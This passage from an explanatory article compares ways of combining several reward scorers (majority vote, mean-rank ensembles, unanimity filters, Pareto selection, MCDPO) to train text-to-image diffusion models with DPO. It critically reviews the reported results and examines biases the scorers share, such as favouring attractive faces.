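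The table supports part of the case for voting. Every model trained on a single scorer does worse than the untuned model on at least one of the four scorers, in some cases far worse. BalancedDPO's lowest win rate is 64.3%.

But BalancedDPO does better than expected if the vote only removed errors. It raised the CLIP score on 78.5% of prompts, compared with 57.9% for the model trained on CLIP's labels. CLIP's labels record exactly which image CLIP scores higher, while the majority sometimes goes against CLIP, so the majority label can't be a more accurate guide to CLIP's scores, though it may be a better guide to what people like. The same applies to PickScore and aesthetics, where BalancedDPO also beats the model trained on that scorer's labels. If voting removed each scorer's individual bias, BalancedDPO should lose some of the score gained by exploiting that bias.

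Majority labels could still be easier to learn from. An image that wins on most scorers may differ from the loser in clearer ways, such as a well-formed face instead of a distorted one, and learning to draw better faces might raise all four scores. Alternatively, the single-scorer models may have had different training settings, or their training may not have worked properly.

The results show signs of the last problem. The model trained on PickScore's labels beat the untuned model on PickScore for only 43.8% of prompts, the lowest PickScore result in the table and about two standard errors below half. The model trained on human choices, which PickScore was built to predict, did so for 56.2%. Among the single-scorer models, only the HPS-trained one has the highest win rate on its own scorer, although Tamboli and colleagues write that models trained on a single metric excel in that metric.

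PickScore's results also show little relation to those of HPS, although both scorers predict general appeal. The CLIP-trained model wins 58.9% of prompts on PickScore and 11.5% on HPS. An error in training or in computing PickScore could produce this, and either error would also affect BalancedDPO, because PickScore is one of the scorers that vote on its training labels and one of those used to evaluate it.

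### The weak and the strong rival

Tamboli and colleagues call the raw sum "vanilla aggregation", but it differs from the summed loss that they criticise. It is also easy to beat, because aesthetics scores dominate the total. If differences within pairs have the same relative spread as scores overall, and the scorers are independent, the raw sum chooses the same winner as aesthetics alone on about 86% of pairs. The results fit this, since the raw-sum model resembles the aesthetics-trained model on every scorer except HPS.

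The normalized sum is a much stronger baseline. BalancedDPO leads it by less than 1 point on HPS, 4 on PickScore and 7 on aesthetics, so its advantage comes mostly from a 36-point lead on CLIP.

That CLIP result looks doubtful. On CLIP, the normalized sum wins only 42.5% of prompts against the untuned model but 60.5% against Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-DPO should be harder to beat, since it beats the untuned model on CLIP. For the other seven models in the table, the CLIP win rate is 5 to 11 points lower against Diffusion-DPO than against the untuned model. If the normalized sum followed this pattern, its win rate against the untuned model would be about 65% to 72%, and BalancedDPO's lead on CLIP would shrink to between 7 and 13 points.

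None of the eight win rates reported for the normalized sum could be a share of 297 prompts either, although every other figure in this comparison could. The normalized-sum model may therefore have been tested on different prompts or with a different procedure. The version that Tamboli and colleagues posted in March 2025 has the same figures, so journal publication didn't resolve the problem. As they stand, the normalized-sum figures are weak evidence that voting works better than adding normalized scores.

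The random-scorer model may be a better test of voting, since it uses the same four scorers with the same influence on average. BalancedDPO beats it by 1 point on HPS, 22 on CLIP, 15 on PickScore and 31 on aesthetics. This comparison is fair only if both models were trained with a refreshed reference model. The table lists the random-scorer model as one of the paper's own variants, which suggests that it was, but the paper doesn't say so.

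BalancedDPO does not compare its method with another research group's method for combining several scorers. One candidate was *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), which trains on several reward models without human labels and appeared at a major computer vision conference the year before BalancedDPO was published in a journal.

### How much of the gain comes from voting?

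BalancedDPO differs from Diffusion-DPO by using majority labels and refreshing the reference model. Tamboli and colleagues tested each change separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5, again using Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Majority labels | Refreshes | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (Diffusion-DPO) | No | 70.7 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.9 | 59.3 |
| Yes | No | 63.0 | 60.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
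| No | Yes | 82.5 | 62.3 | 46.1 | 43.4 | 58.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 74.3 |

Majority labels alone did not improve on Diffusion-DPO. They lowered the win rate by 8 points on HPS and 9 on PickScore, each about two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The gains of 4 points on CLIP and 1 on aesthetics are within the margin of error. Refreshes alone raised the win rate on HPS and CLIP but lowered it on PickScore and aesthetics. The paper's claim that both partial versions still outperform Diffusion-DPO is therefore true only on some scorers.

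The two changes together raised the average by 15 points, although each alone slightly lowered it. Tamboli and colleagues say this is because frequent refreshes can make a model overfit to a single scorer, while a panel's labels keep it from being pulled too far towards one metric. This is plausible, because refreshes let the generator drift further and so would amplify the effects of both good and bad labels. The results partly fit this explanation, in that the four scorers come in the same order with majority labels whether or not there are refreshes (HPS highest, then CLIP, aesthetics and PickScore). But PickScore rose from slightly below half to well above it, which amplification alone can't explain.

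The paper omits details needed to tell how much the vote itself contributed. One is where the model with refreshes but no vote got its labels. If it used human choices, switching to majority labels raises the average by 16 points with refreshes and lowers it by 3 points without them. If it used a single scorer's labels, and the single-scorer models also had refreshes, its results should match those of one of these models, but they don't.

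The other missing detail is whether the single-scorer models had refreshes. If they did, they should be compared with the full BalancedDPO model, which averages 74.3%, about 17 points more than the best single-scorer model (57.6%). If they didn't, they should be compared with the model trained on majority labels without refreshes, which averages 56.2%, slightly less than the model trained on PickScore's labels alone. Voting would then mainly prevent very poor results on any one scorer rather than raise the average.

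A clearer experiment would train models on every type of label, with and without refreshes, several times each. The single-scorer models with refreshes would matter most, because they would show whether refreshes can produce similar gains without a vote.

### Did the vote filter out any biases?

None of these win rates measures a bias directly. The four scorers that chose the training labels also judged the results, so a high win rate shows that the generator learned to produce what they reward. If HPS and PickScore share a bias toward fantasy art, a generator that makes everything look like fantasy art would win more often on both. Jang and colleagues, whose method also gets its training signal from scorers, acknowledge that the accuracy of those scorers limits how good the alignment can be.

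The evidence about bias consists of example images. Tamboli and colleagues use the same four prompts that illustrate each scorer's faults to argue that BalancedDPO keeps the polish of the aesthetics-trained model without losing the content of the prompt. Other examples compare it with Diffusion-DPO and the untuned model. Only BalancedDPO gives a pirate guinea pig its hat and puts a helicopter over Times Square. All three models fail to place a pin on San Francisco on a map of the United States. These examples illustrate what the method can do, but Tamboli and colleagues chose them and don't report how often each model leaves out an object or oversaturates an image.

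The claim that the majority acts as a "consensus filter" also came after the main experiments. It doesn't appear in the version that Tamboli and colleagues posted in March 2025, which already has the same results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. For the journal version, they added two more generators and an explanation of the rival ways to combine scores, but no test of whether the vote removes a particular bias.

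Such a test could use an easily measured bias, such as a preference for higher saturation. A researcher could check whether the aesthetics scorer has this bias and the other three don't, then compare the saturation of images from the aesthetics-trained model and from BalancedDPO. If voting filters out the bias, BalancedDPO's images should be less saturated.

The paper also reports no human study. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) includes one for SDXL, with separate questions about how well images match the text, how realistic and attractive they are, and which are better overall. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses existing human choices from Pick-a-Pic's validation set to check how often a trained generator's implicit reward agrees with them, and reports more than 60% agreement for its best version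 of Diffusion-DPO. The same check would show whether majority labels bring a generator closer to human preferences than a single scorer's labels do, without using any of the four scorers as a judge.

No independent replication of BalancedDPO was known by early October 2026. The authors have released their code, so other researchers can look up the missing training details and repeat the comparison with the normalized sum.

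## Do other ways of combining the scorers work better?

Averaging the scorers' rankings of many images works nearly as well as using the best single scorer, and the developer doesn't have to know in advance which scorer that is. Keeping only the pairs on which every scorer agrees gives cleaner labels, but it discards most of the data, including all the pairs that show how to weigh one quality against another. Two other methods, CaPO and MCDPO, also learn from pairs on which the scorers disagree, but they protect less against a scorer that is simply wrong than a majority vote does.

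### Averaging ranks

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined nine scorers with a mean-rank ensemble, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) extended the work. The generator makes 16 candidate images for a prompt, and each scorer ranks them from 1 (best) to 16. The ensemble averages the nine ranks of each image. DPO then trains on the image with the best average as the winner and the one with the worst as the loser.

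With two candidates, averaging the scorers' ranks gives the same label as a majority vote. With 16, an image that one scorer ranks $r$ has beaten $16-r$ others on that scorer's ranking, so its mean rank reflects all 135 votes in its 15 head-to-head contests. Social choice theorists call this the Borda count. Unlike majority labels, mean ranks can't form a cycle. In the earlier three-scorer cycle, all three images have a mean rank of 2, so they tie.

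Mean rank also recovers some information about the size of a lead. In the earlier example of the fox and the grandfather clock, three tiny leads outvoted a very large lead on CLIP. Suppose there are 14 other images for that prompt, with scores spread as Tamboli and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.5. About ten of them would score between the two fox images on CLIP, and usually none would on the other three scorers. The image with the clock would rank about 11 places above the other fox image on CLIP and about one place below it on each of the other scorers, so it would have the better mean rank.

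The drawback is that the label now depends on the other candidates. Without those 14 images, the clockless fox wins again. This violates the independence condition that majority labels satisfy, although here the extra images improve the label.

### Results on two inpainting models

The experiments tested inpainting, in which a model fills in a masked part of a picture to match a prompt. Yuan and colleagues used two generators, the diffusion model BrushNet and the newer, transformer-based FLUX.1 Fill. The panel included the six scorers introduced earlier and three others. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt. UnifiedReward is a general-purpose reward model, and Perception Encoder matches images with text much as CLIP does.

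For the first comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained each generator on each scorer's labels with the same settings. GPT-4, which was not used for labelling, marked the results out of 100, with up to 40 points for aesthetics, 30 for structure and 30 for matching the prompt. The table shows GPT-4's average marks on two sets of test images, BrushBench and EditBench.

| Source of labels | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
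|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random pairs | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 81.6 | 58.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| Mean-rank ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The ensemble comes second in three columns and sixth in the last, where Perception Encoder and ImageReward, not shown here, also beat it. But the best single scorer changes with the generator. PickScore works best on BrushNet and HPSv2 on FLUX.1 Fill. Using HPSv2 instead of PickScore on BrushNet would lose 2.8 points on BrushBench, while the ensemble is never more than 0.64 points behind the best scorer.

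This advantage is modest. Someone who used PickScore for both generators would be at most 1.1 points behind the best scorer and would do about as well as the ensemble on average (83.5 against 83.4 on BrushBench, 63.3 for both on EditBench). The ensemble mainly protects against choosing a scorer like HPSv2 for the wrong generator. Many of the differences are also small compared with the uncertainty in GPT-4's marks. Yuan and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points for those marks on these generators.

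The ensemble did better in a second set of experiments, which varied the number of candidates and training examples after a search for good training settings. Yuan and colleagues report that it outperformed both PickScore and HPSv2. When HPSv2 supplied the labels, several scorers' scores kept rising with more training while GPT-4's marks fell in the later stages, a typical sign of reward hacking. But on BrushNet, the learning rate for HPSv2 was ten times the ensemble's and 100 times PickScore's, so overly aggressive training may explain some of the decline in GPT-4's marks.

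With the tuned settings, ensemble training raised the marks GPT-4 gave on BrushBench by 3.7 points for both models, from 79.4 to 83.1 for BrushNet and from 83.9 to 87.6 for FLUX.1 Fill. Aesthetics accounted for 3.2 of those points for BrushNet and 2.5 for FLUX.1 Fill. The EditBench marks are less reliable, because the paper gives both 61.2 and 72.4 for BrushNet with the same learning rate and $\beta$.

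On 500 pairs of inpainted images, GPT-4 agreed with volunteers' choices 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore, so it's a somewhat better judge than the scorers. Shen and colleagues also ran a blind study in which 30 volunteers compared the ensemble-trained FLUX.1 Fill with rival inpainting systems, using 100 pairs for each. The volunteers preferred it to HD-Painter by 62% to 15% and to PowerPaint by 47% to 18%, and called the remaining pairs ties. These comparisons support the finished system, but they don't show whether people prefer the ensemble's labels to those of PickScore or HPSv2, because the rivals also use different underlying generators.

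### Two scorers with opposite tastes

Yuan and colleagues noticed in example images that training on HPSv2's labels produces bright, intricate and vivid pictures, while training on PickScore's produces dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. They suggest this is why the best scorer depends on the generator. BrushNet's pictures are already vibrant, so HPSv2 makes them too vivid and PickScore works better. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, which benefit from HPSv2.

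They also had GPT-4 rate brightness, composition and colour on BrushBench:

| Generator | Source of labels | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Mean-rank ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Mean-rank ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
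| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

On BrushNet, the ensemble is 74% to 82% of the way from PickScore to HPSv2, although Yuan and colleagues write that it "falls squarely between the two". It should be nearer the middle if the other seven scorers had no leaning of their own, so some of them probably lean the same way as HPSv2. On FLUX.1 Fill, the ensemble is slightly more than halfway towards HPSv2, but the two scorers are only 0.5 to 1.2 points apart. Under Qwen3-VL, a second vision-language judge, the ensemble is also nearer HPSv2 on BrushNet, but it is nearer PickScore on FLUX.1 Fill, where the gaps are even smaller.

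The ratings therefore show the ensemble averaging two opposed biases. On BrushNet, it weakens HPSv2's bias but keeps most of it. The table has no row for the untuned generators, so we can't tell whether training on PickScore's labels makes pictures duller than they were or only less vivid than training on HPSv2's labels does. On BrushNet, training on PickScore's labels lowered the average HPSv2 score on BrushBench from 27.51 to 27.32, which is some evidence that the biases are really opposed there. On FLUX.1 Fill, it raised that score slightly.

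To find the source of these biases, Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data and had GPT-4 rate the winners and losers. In HPSv2's data, the winners scored 1.4 points higher on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. The differences in HPSv2's data could explain why it favours vivid images, but the near-zero differences in Pick-a-Pic don't explain why PickScore would favour muted ones. PickScore may simply be neutral and seem to favour muted images only in comparison with HPSv2.

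### Why some reward hacking remained

In the 2026 extension, Yuan and colleagues conclude that their original ensemble is still vulnerable to reward hacking. They compared it with CaPO, the training method from *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*. On FLUX.1 Fill, the ensemble beat CaPO on eight of the nine scorers but got a lower mark than CaPO from GPT-4. They take this as a sign that the ensemble had learned to raise the scores rather than improve the images. The evidence is weaker on BrushNet, where the ensemble led on only five of the nine scorers.

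Their remedy, the calibrated ensemble or CaEN, changes how the generator learns from the ranks. For each scorer, an image gets the share of other candidates that it beats, and CaEN averages these shares over the scorers. In the notation used earlier, with $N$ candidates and $K$ scorers,

$$u(x_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}\{r_k(c,x_i) > r_k(c,x_j)\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the comparison in braces is true and 0 if not. Training then minimizes

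$$L_{\text{CaEN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(u(x^w)-u(x^l)-\beta\, l_\theta\big)^2\Big],$$

where $l_\theta$ again measures how far the generator has shifted towards the winner, estimated from noise-prediction errors. If the winner's mean rank is 3 and the loser's is 13, the target for $\beta l_\theta$ is $10/15$, or 0.67. Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin, but this loss pushes the generator back if it overshoots. The target can never exceed 1, which corresponds to a preference of 73%.

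Yuan and colleagues also tried two simpler changes to the ensemble. GPT-4's BrushBench marks for all the versions are:

| Method | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Original mean-rank ensemble | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| Without VQAScore | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Scorers weighted by GPT-4 mark | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| CaPO | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| CaEN | 83.7 | 88.5 |

CaEN improves on the original ensemble but only matches CaPO, and on FLUX.1 Fill both simpler changes do better. Dropping VQAScore makes sense, since training on its labels alone did no better than leaving the generators untuned. Yuan and colleagues found that CaEN amplifies biases that several scorers share. To offset this, they gave extra weight to CLIP and Perception Encoder, so CaEN's result depends partly on weights chosen by hand.

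The weighted ensemble's result raises doubts about the whole comparison. This ensemble weights each scorer by the GPT-4 mark of the model trained on that scorer's labels. For FLUX.1 Fill, these marks differ by at most about 2%, so the weights are almost equal. Such weights can reorder two candidates only when the candidates' mean ranks are tied or nearly tied, so most of the labels should have stayed the same. Yet the ensemble's GPT-4 mark rose by 1.6 points. If such a small change in the labels can have this effect, ordinary variation between training runs may be large enough to explain CaEN's gain of 0.9 points as well.

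None of these experiments includes a majority vote on pairs. They show that averaging can moderate an individual bias, but not whether mean rank does so better than voting.

### Keeping only unanimous pairs

A unanimity rule keeps a pair only if every scorer prefers the same image. If three independent scorers are each right 65% of the time, as in the earlier example, all three are right on 27.5% of pairs and all three are wrong on $0.35^3 = 4.3\%$. The rule therefore keeps 31.8% of the pairs and labels 86.5% of those correctly. A majority vote keeps every pair but labels only 71.8% correctly.

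Requiring unanimity discards the pairs with a 2–1 vote. On these, the majority is right exactly 65% of the time, no better than a single scorer, but the pairs are still useful. Out of 100,000 pairs, majority voting gives 71,825 correct labels and 28,175 wrong ones, a surplus of 43,650. Unanimity gives 27,463 correct and 4,288 wrong, a surplus of 23,175. If wrong labels cancel correct ones during training, majority voting gets more out of a fixed set of images. But each unanimous pair contributes more on average, a surplus of 0.73 compared with 0.44 under majority voting. Unanimity is therefore more attractive when images are cheap to generate and training is expensive.

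Requiring unanimity quickly becomes impractical as the panel grows. Four independent scorers with 65% accuracy would all agree on 19.4% of pairs, and nine would all agree on only 2.1%. Real scorers agree more often because their errors are correlated, but that correlation also makes their agreement weaker evidence that the label is right.

Requiring unanimity keeps most of a biased scorer's mistakes out of the data, but it can't correct them as a majority of accurate scorers can. If one scorer in a panel of four is always wrong on certain pairs, such as those where the worse image has stronger colours, it blocks every correct label for those pairs. A label survives only when the other three scorers are wrong too. If those three are each right 80% of the time, this happens on just 0.8% of the pairs, so the damage is small, but the generator never gets a correct label that would teach it to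 avoid the bias. A majority vote would label 51.2% of the same pairs correctly and 10.4% incorrectly, with ties on the rest.

### A winner that is no worse on any quality

Developers also apply this idea to separate qualities of an image. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, built a scorer for images and videos that answers about 60 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the movement is smooth. A weighted sum of the answers gives a total score, and partial sums give scores on five dimensions for images and nine for videos. Their rule uses a pair for training only if the loser doesn't score higher than the winner on any dimension. This guards against trade-offs between qualities, but because all the scores come from one model, it doesn't guard against errors shared across that model's answers.

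This selection is easy to apply when a developer can generate more material. For their main video experiment, Xu and colleagues started with about 22,000 prompts and four videos for each, and kept roughly 9,400 pairs after the selection.

To test the rule itself, they trained a video generator, CogVideoX-5B, on about 5,000 pairs selected with or without it. The ordinary selection required the winner's total score to lead by at least 0.8. The version with the rule lowered this to 0.6 to get a similar number of pairs. VisionReward then scored the results:

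| Dimension | Untuned score | Change after DPO | Change after DPO with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alignment | 1.733 | −0.036 | +0.033 |
| Quality | 0.660 | +0.020 | +0.028 |
| Motion | 0.053 | −0.019 | −0.011 |
| Physics | 0.344 | +0.012 | +0.012 |
| Shape preservation | 0.653 | +0.088 | +0.068 |
| Total (all dimensions) | 4.303 | +0.212 | +0.270 |

The rule increased the total gain by about a quarter. DPO with the rule improved prompt alignment, which ordinary DPO made worse. However, a label that is consistent on every quality doesn't guarantee that they all improve. The motion score still fell below that of the untuned generator, even though no training pair favoured the video with less motion.

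The evidence is also limited because the experiment used VisionReward both to select the pairs and to evaluate the outcome. The paper's human evaluation compares VisionReward with other scorers and datasets, and does not isolate the effect of the rule. Without the rule, 3,814 of the 5,270 pairs already met its condition, so the experiment mainly shows the effect of replacing the other 28%.

### What consistent pairs fail to teach

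*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* applies a similar filter to human choices between pairs of images, to train a scorer that can judge images while they are still noisy. If the chosen image has finer detail but matches the prompt less well, the human label may be wrong for the noisy versions, because noise hides the detail first. The paper therefore looks for pairs in which the chosen image is better in several respects.

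The strictest version keeps a pair only if the image the user chose scores at least as high as the other on aesthetics, CLIP and VQAScore. This keeps 101,573 (20%) of Pick-a-Pic's 511,840 pairs with a clear winner. Allowing the chosen image to score up to half a point lower on aesthetics keeps 168,539 pairs, and allowing up to a full point keeps 201,885.

The filter of medium strictness worked best. With the strictest filter, according to the paper, the new scorer focused too much on aesthetics and neglected the prompt, although two of the three conditions concerned the prompt. With the loosest filter, the scorer couldn't judge aesthetics.

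One possible explanation is that strict filtering lets a model predict the label from any single criterion. If the winner is always at least as attractive as the loser, for example, the model can fit nearly every label by learning about attractiveness alone. To learn that a beautiful image of the wrong thing should lose, it needs pairs on which the criteria disagree. The same problem could affect a generator trained on unanimous pairs. Every label would be consistent with every scorer, but the data wouldn't show which quality should come first when the generator can't improve them all.

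Jang and colleagues also object that such filtering wastes data. The strict filter discards four-fifths of Pick-a-Pic's clear choices, which people had already made at some expense. The objection is weaker when scorers label generated images, because a developer can generate more until enough pairs pass. Doing so still takes computing time and doesn't replace the missing examples of conflict.

### Calibrated scores and Pareto selection

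CaPO keeps some of these conflicts. Like the mean-rank ensemble, it generates 16 images per prompt and compares each with the other 15, but it gives more credit for a clear win than for a narrow one. For scorer $k$, the calibrated score of image $x_i$ is

$$u_k(x_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma\big(r_k(c,x_i)-r_k(c,x_j)\big).$$

This is the share of other candidates that the image is expected to beat under the Bradley–Terry model. It always lies between 0 and 1, but that alone doesn't make the scorers comparable. A lead of 3 on HPSv3 gives 0.95, while a lead of 0.1 on CLIP, which is large for that scorer, gives only 0.52. The CaPO paper adjusts the scorers that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. CaEN avoids the problem by counting only wins and losses, but this gives a narrow win the same weight as a clear one.

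CaPO chooses pairs by Pareto selection. An image dominates another if it scores at least as high under every scorer. Images that no other image dominates form the upper frontier and can serve as winners. Images at the opposite end, which dominate no others, form the lower frontier and can serve as losers. The method draws one image from each group. Suppose four of the candidates have these invented scores:

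| Image | Matches the prompt | Aesthetics | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | upper frontier |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | upper frontier |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | lower frontier |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | lower frontier |

A is faithful and B is beautiful, and CaPO never trains the generator to prefer one to the other. It can pair A with C or B with D, where the winner is better in both respects. It can also pair A with D, although D is slightly more attractive, so its selection is less strict than a unanimity rule. CaPO averages each image's calibrated scores and uses the difference between the two averages as the target in the same kind of squared loss as CaEN. For A and D, the averages are 0.6 and 0.3, so the target is 0.3.

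The CaPO paper tests this with three scorers: MPS for general preference, VQAScore for matching the prompt and VILA for aesthetics. It compares Pareto selection with summing the calibrated scores, and with training a separate model on each scorer and then merging the models' weights. The table gives win rates against the untuned generator for models trained with CaPO's loss.

| Generator | Method | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
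|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Summed scores | 61.2 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| SDXL | Merged models | 59.4 | 52.8 | 77.6 |
| SDXL | Pareto selection | 61.2 | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| SD3-Medium | Summed scores | 57.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| SD3-Medium | Merged models | 59.4 | 54.9 | 67.6 |
| SD3-Medium | Pareto selection | 59.0 | 55.7 | 69.3 |

Pareto selection matches or beats summing the scores everywhere, but its only large gains are in aesthetics. Its advantage over merging the models is at most about 2 points. On SDXL, a model trained on VILA alone reached 83.1% on VILA but only 49.6% on VQAScore. Compared with that model, combining the scorers lowers the aesthetics result by 4 points and raises the prompt-matching result by 5.

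These win rates come from the same scorers used for training. On GenEval, a separate test of whether images contain the right objects, numbers and colours, CaPO raised the overall score from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for SD3-Medium. This shows that the complete method improves more than its own scorers' ratings, but the experiments didn't compare the ways of combining scorers on GenEval, and they didn't include a majority vote.

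Pareto selection is vulnerable to a single biased scorer, because an image that one scorer ranks first, with no ties, is never dominated, however low the others score it. One scorer can therefore put an image among the possible winners, which a majority vote prevents. CaPO's loss limits the damage because its target depends on the average score. If the image chosen as the loser has the higher average, the target is negative and training favours that image instead.

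The method also suits small panels better than large ones. With three independent scorers, an average of about 6.5 of 16 images would be on the upper frontier. With nine, the average would be at least 15.5, so the frontier would exclude almost no images. It would exclude more if the scorers were correlated.

### A separate label for each quality

MCDPO, Jang and colleagues' method, doesn't combine the scores into one label at all. As described earlier, it tells the generator during training which image won on each quality. Let $\gamma_i$ be 1 if the first image wins on quality $i$, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. With $r_i$ for the score on that quality and $w_i$ for its weight, the generator should learn the reward

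$$r_\gamma(c,x) = \sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i\, r_i(c,x).$$

For a pair whose outcomes are recorded in $\gamma$, the first image's lead under this reward is

$$r_\gamma(c,x^1)-r_\gamma(c,x^2) = \sum_i w_i\,\big|r_i(c,x^1)-r_i(c,x^2)\big|,$$

which can't be negative. A loss on one quality reverses that quality's sign, so every term agrees with the training label. In the bicycle example, a label of "win on the prompt, lose on aesthetics" makes the correct but dull image the right answer without teaching the generator that dull light is good. The reversed pair, labelled "lose on the prompt, win on aesthetics", teaches it about the better light. Jang and colleagues derive this for an ideal generator that can represent a different reward for every combination of outcomes, which a real network can only approximate.

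A quality that is easy to learn can still keep the generator from learning the others, because once that quality makes the generator confident about a pair, the loss is nearly zero and the harder qualities get little training. MCDPO hides some outcomes at random by setting them to 0, so that the generator can't always rely on the easy quality.

When generating an image, MCDPO computes two predictions, one for winning on the chosen qualities and one for losing, and amplifies the difference between them. This adapts classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making diffusion models follow a prompt more closely. Users can change the emphasis on each quality without retraining the model, whereas majority labels fix the trade-off between qualities during training.

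Jang and colleagues report that MCDPO outperforms their baselines on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 18% of the training data and on SDXL with 3%. They also find that MCDPO trained only on conflicting pairs does better than standard DPO trained on randomly chosen pairs. This result supports their objection to filtering, since a unanimity rule discards conflicting pairs. It doesn't show that MCDPO is better than majority voting, because standard DPO doesn't combine several scorers' votes.

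MCDPO is best suited to scorers that accurately measure different qualities. It doesn't let the other scorers outvote one that is wrong. If the aesthetics scorer wrongly rates images as more beautiful when they are more saturated, the generator learns to associate winning on aesthetics with stronger colours, so it will produce a more saturated image when a user asks for a more beautiful one.

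## Which biases do the scorers share?

The best-documented shared bias concerns faces. Four scorers trained on human preferences give higher scores to more attractive faces, even when the prompt doesn't mention attractiveness. Several also mark down deliberately ugly or sad images, and at least two favour White faces. If most of a panel has such a bias, a majority vote passes it on to the generator.

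### Why scorers make the same mistakes

Scorers may share biases because they rely on the same network. All four scorers in BalancedDPO depend on CLIP, so if its encoder fails to capture a detail, such as an extra finger, all four may miss it.

Scorers can also share biases because their training data is similar. ImageReward and HPSv2, for example, both use prompts from DiffusionDB. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Preferences to Prejudice* that HPSv2's dataset and Pick-a-Pic both strongly favour images of White people. The scorers trained on them inherited and amplified this bias.

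The raters may also be biased. If most people share a taste, two teams could hire different raters, show them different images, train different networks and still end up with the same bias. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with attractive faces.

### People rank attractive faces higher

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. They believed that AI had made all the faces, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The researchers asked some participants to rank by image fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, the participants rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

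The main test compares only the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally faithful. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger with the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). Chance is an unlikely explanation for these results, but the p-values don't measure the size of the effect.

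A simulated leaderboard gives some idea of its size. Mannering and colleagues matched the more attractive AI faces against the less attractive photographs and decided each contest by the participants' rankings. The AI faces led by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of contests. When the photographs were the more attractive side, the photographs led by 12 Elo points, although the gap in attractiveness was also smaller (10 points on the attractiveness scale instead of 34).

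Mannering and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in both results. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have rated some faces as attractive because they had already ranked them highly.

### Four scorers have the same bias

Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ photographs with a network that changes one facial attribute at a time, such as hair colour or age. They used 40 attributes at four random strengths each, producing 16,000 images. Seven scorers then graded each image paired with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how strongly each scorer's grades correlated with the edits.

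| Scorer | Built on | Strongest correlate | Correlation with attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | attractiveness | 0.68 |
| PickScore | CLIP | attractiveness | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | attractiveness | 0.52 |
| MPS | CLIP | attractiveness | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | CLIP | blond hair (0.37) | outside the top five, so at most 0.31 |
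| CLIP | – | heavy makeup (−0.33) | outside the top five, so at most 0.27 |

This bias probably comes from the preference data, since the shared network doesn't explain it. CLIP lacks the bias, but three scorers fine-tuned from CLIP have it, and so does HPSv3, which uses a different network. Mannering and colleagues treat LAION-Aesthetics as a control because it didn't learn from preference comparisons, but it did learn from people's ratings of single images. Human judgements evidently don't produce the bias to the same degree in every dataset.

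ImageReward's annotators were instructed to judge prompt matching, fidelity and harmlessness, with less emphasis on personal taste than in the other datasets. This may explain ImageReward's lower correlation, and the effect of the instructions in the user study is consistent with this explanation. More detailed captions, written by a language model, removed ImageReward's correlation and tended to weaken, but not remove, the correlation for the other preference scorers.

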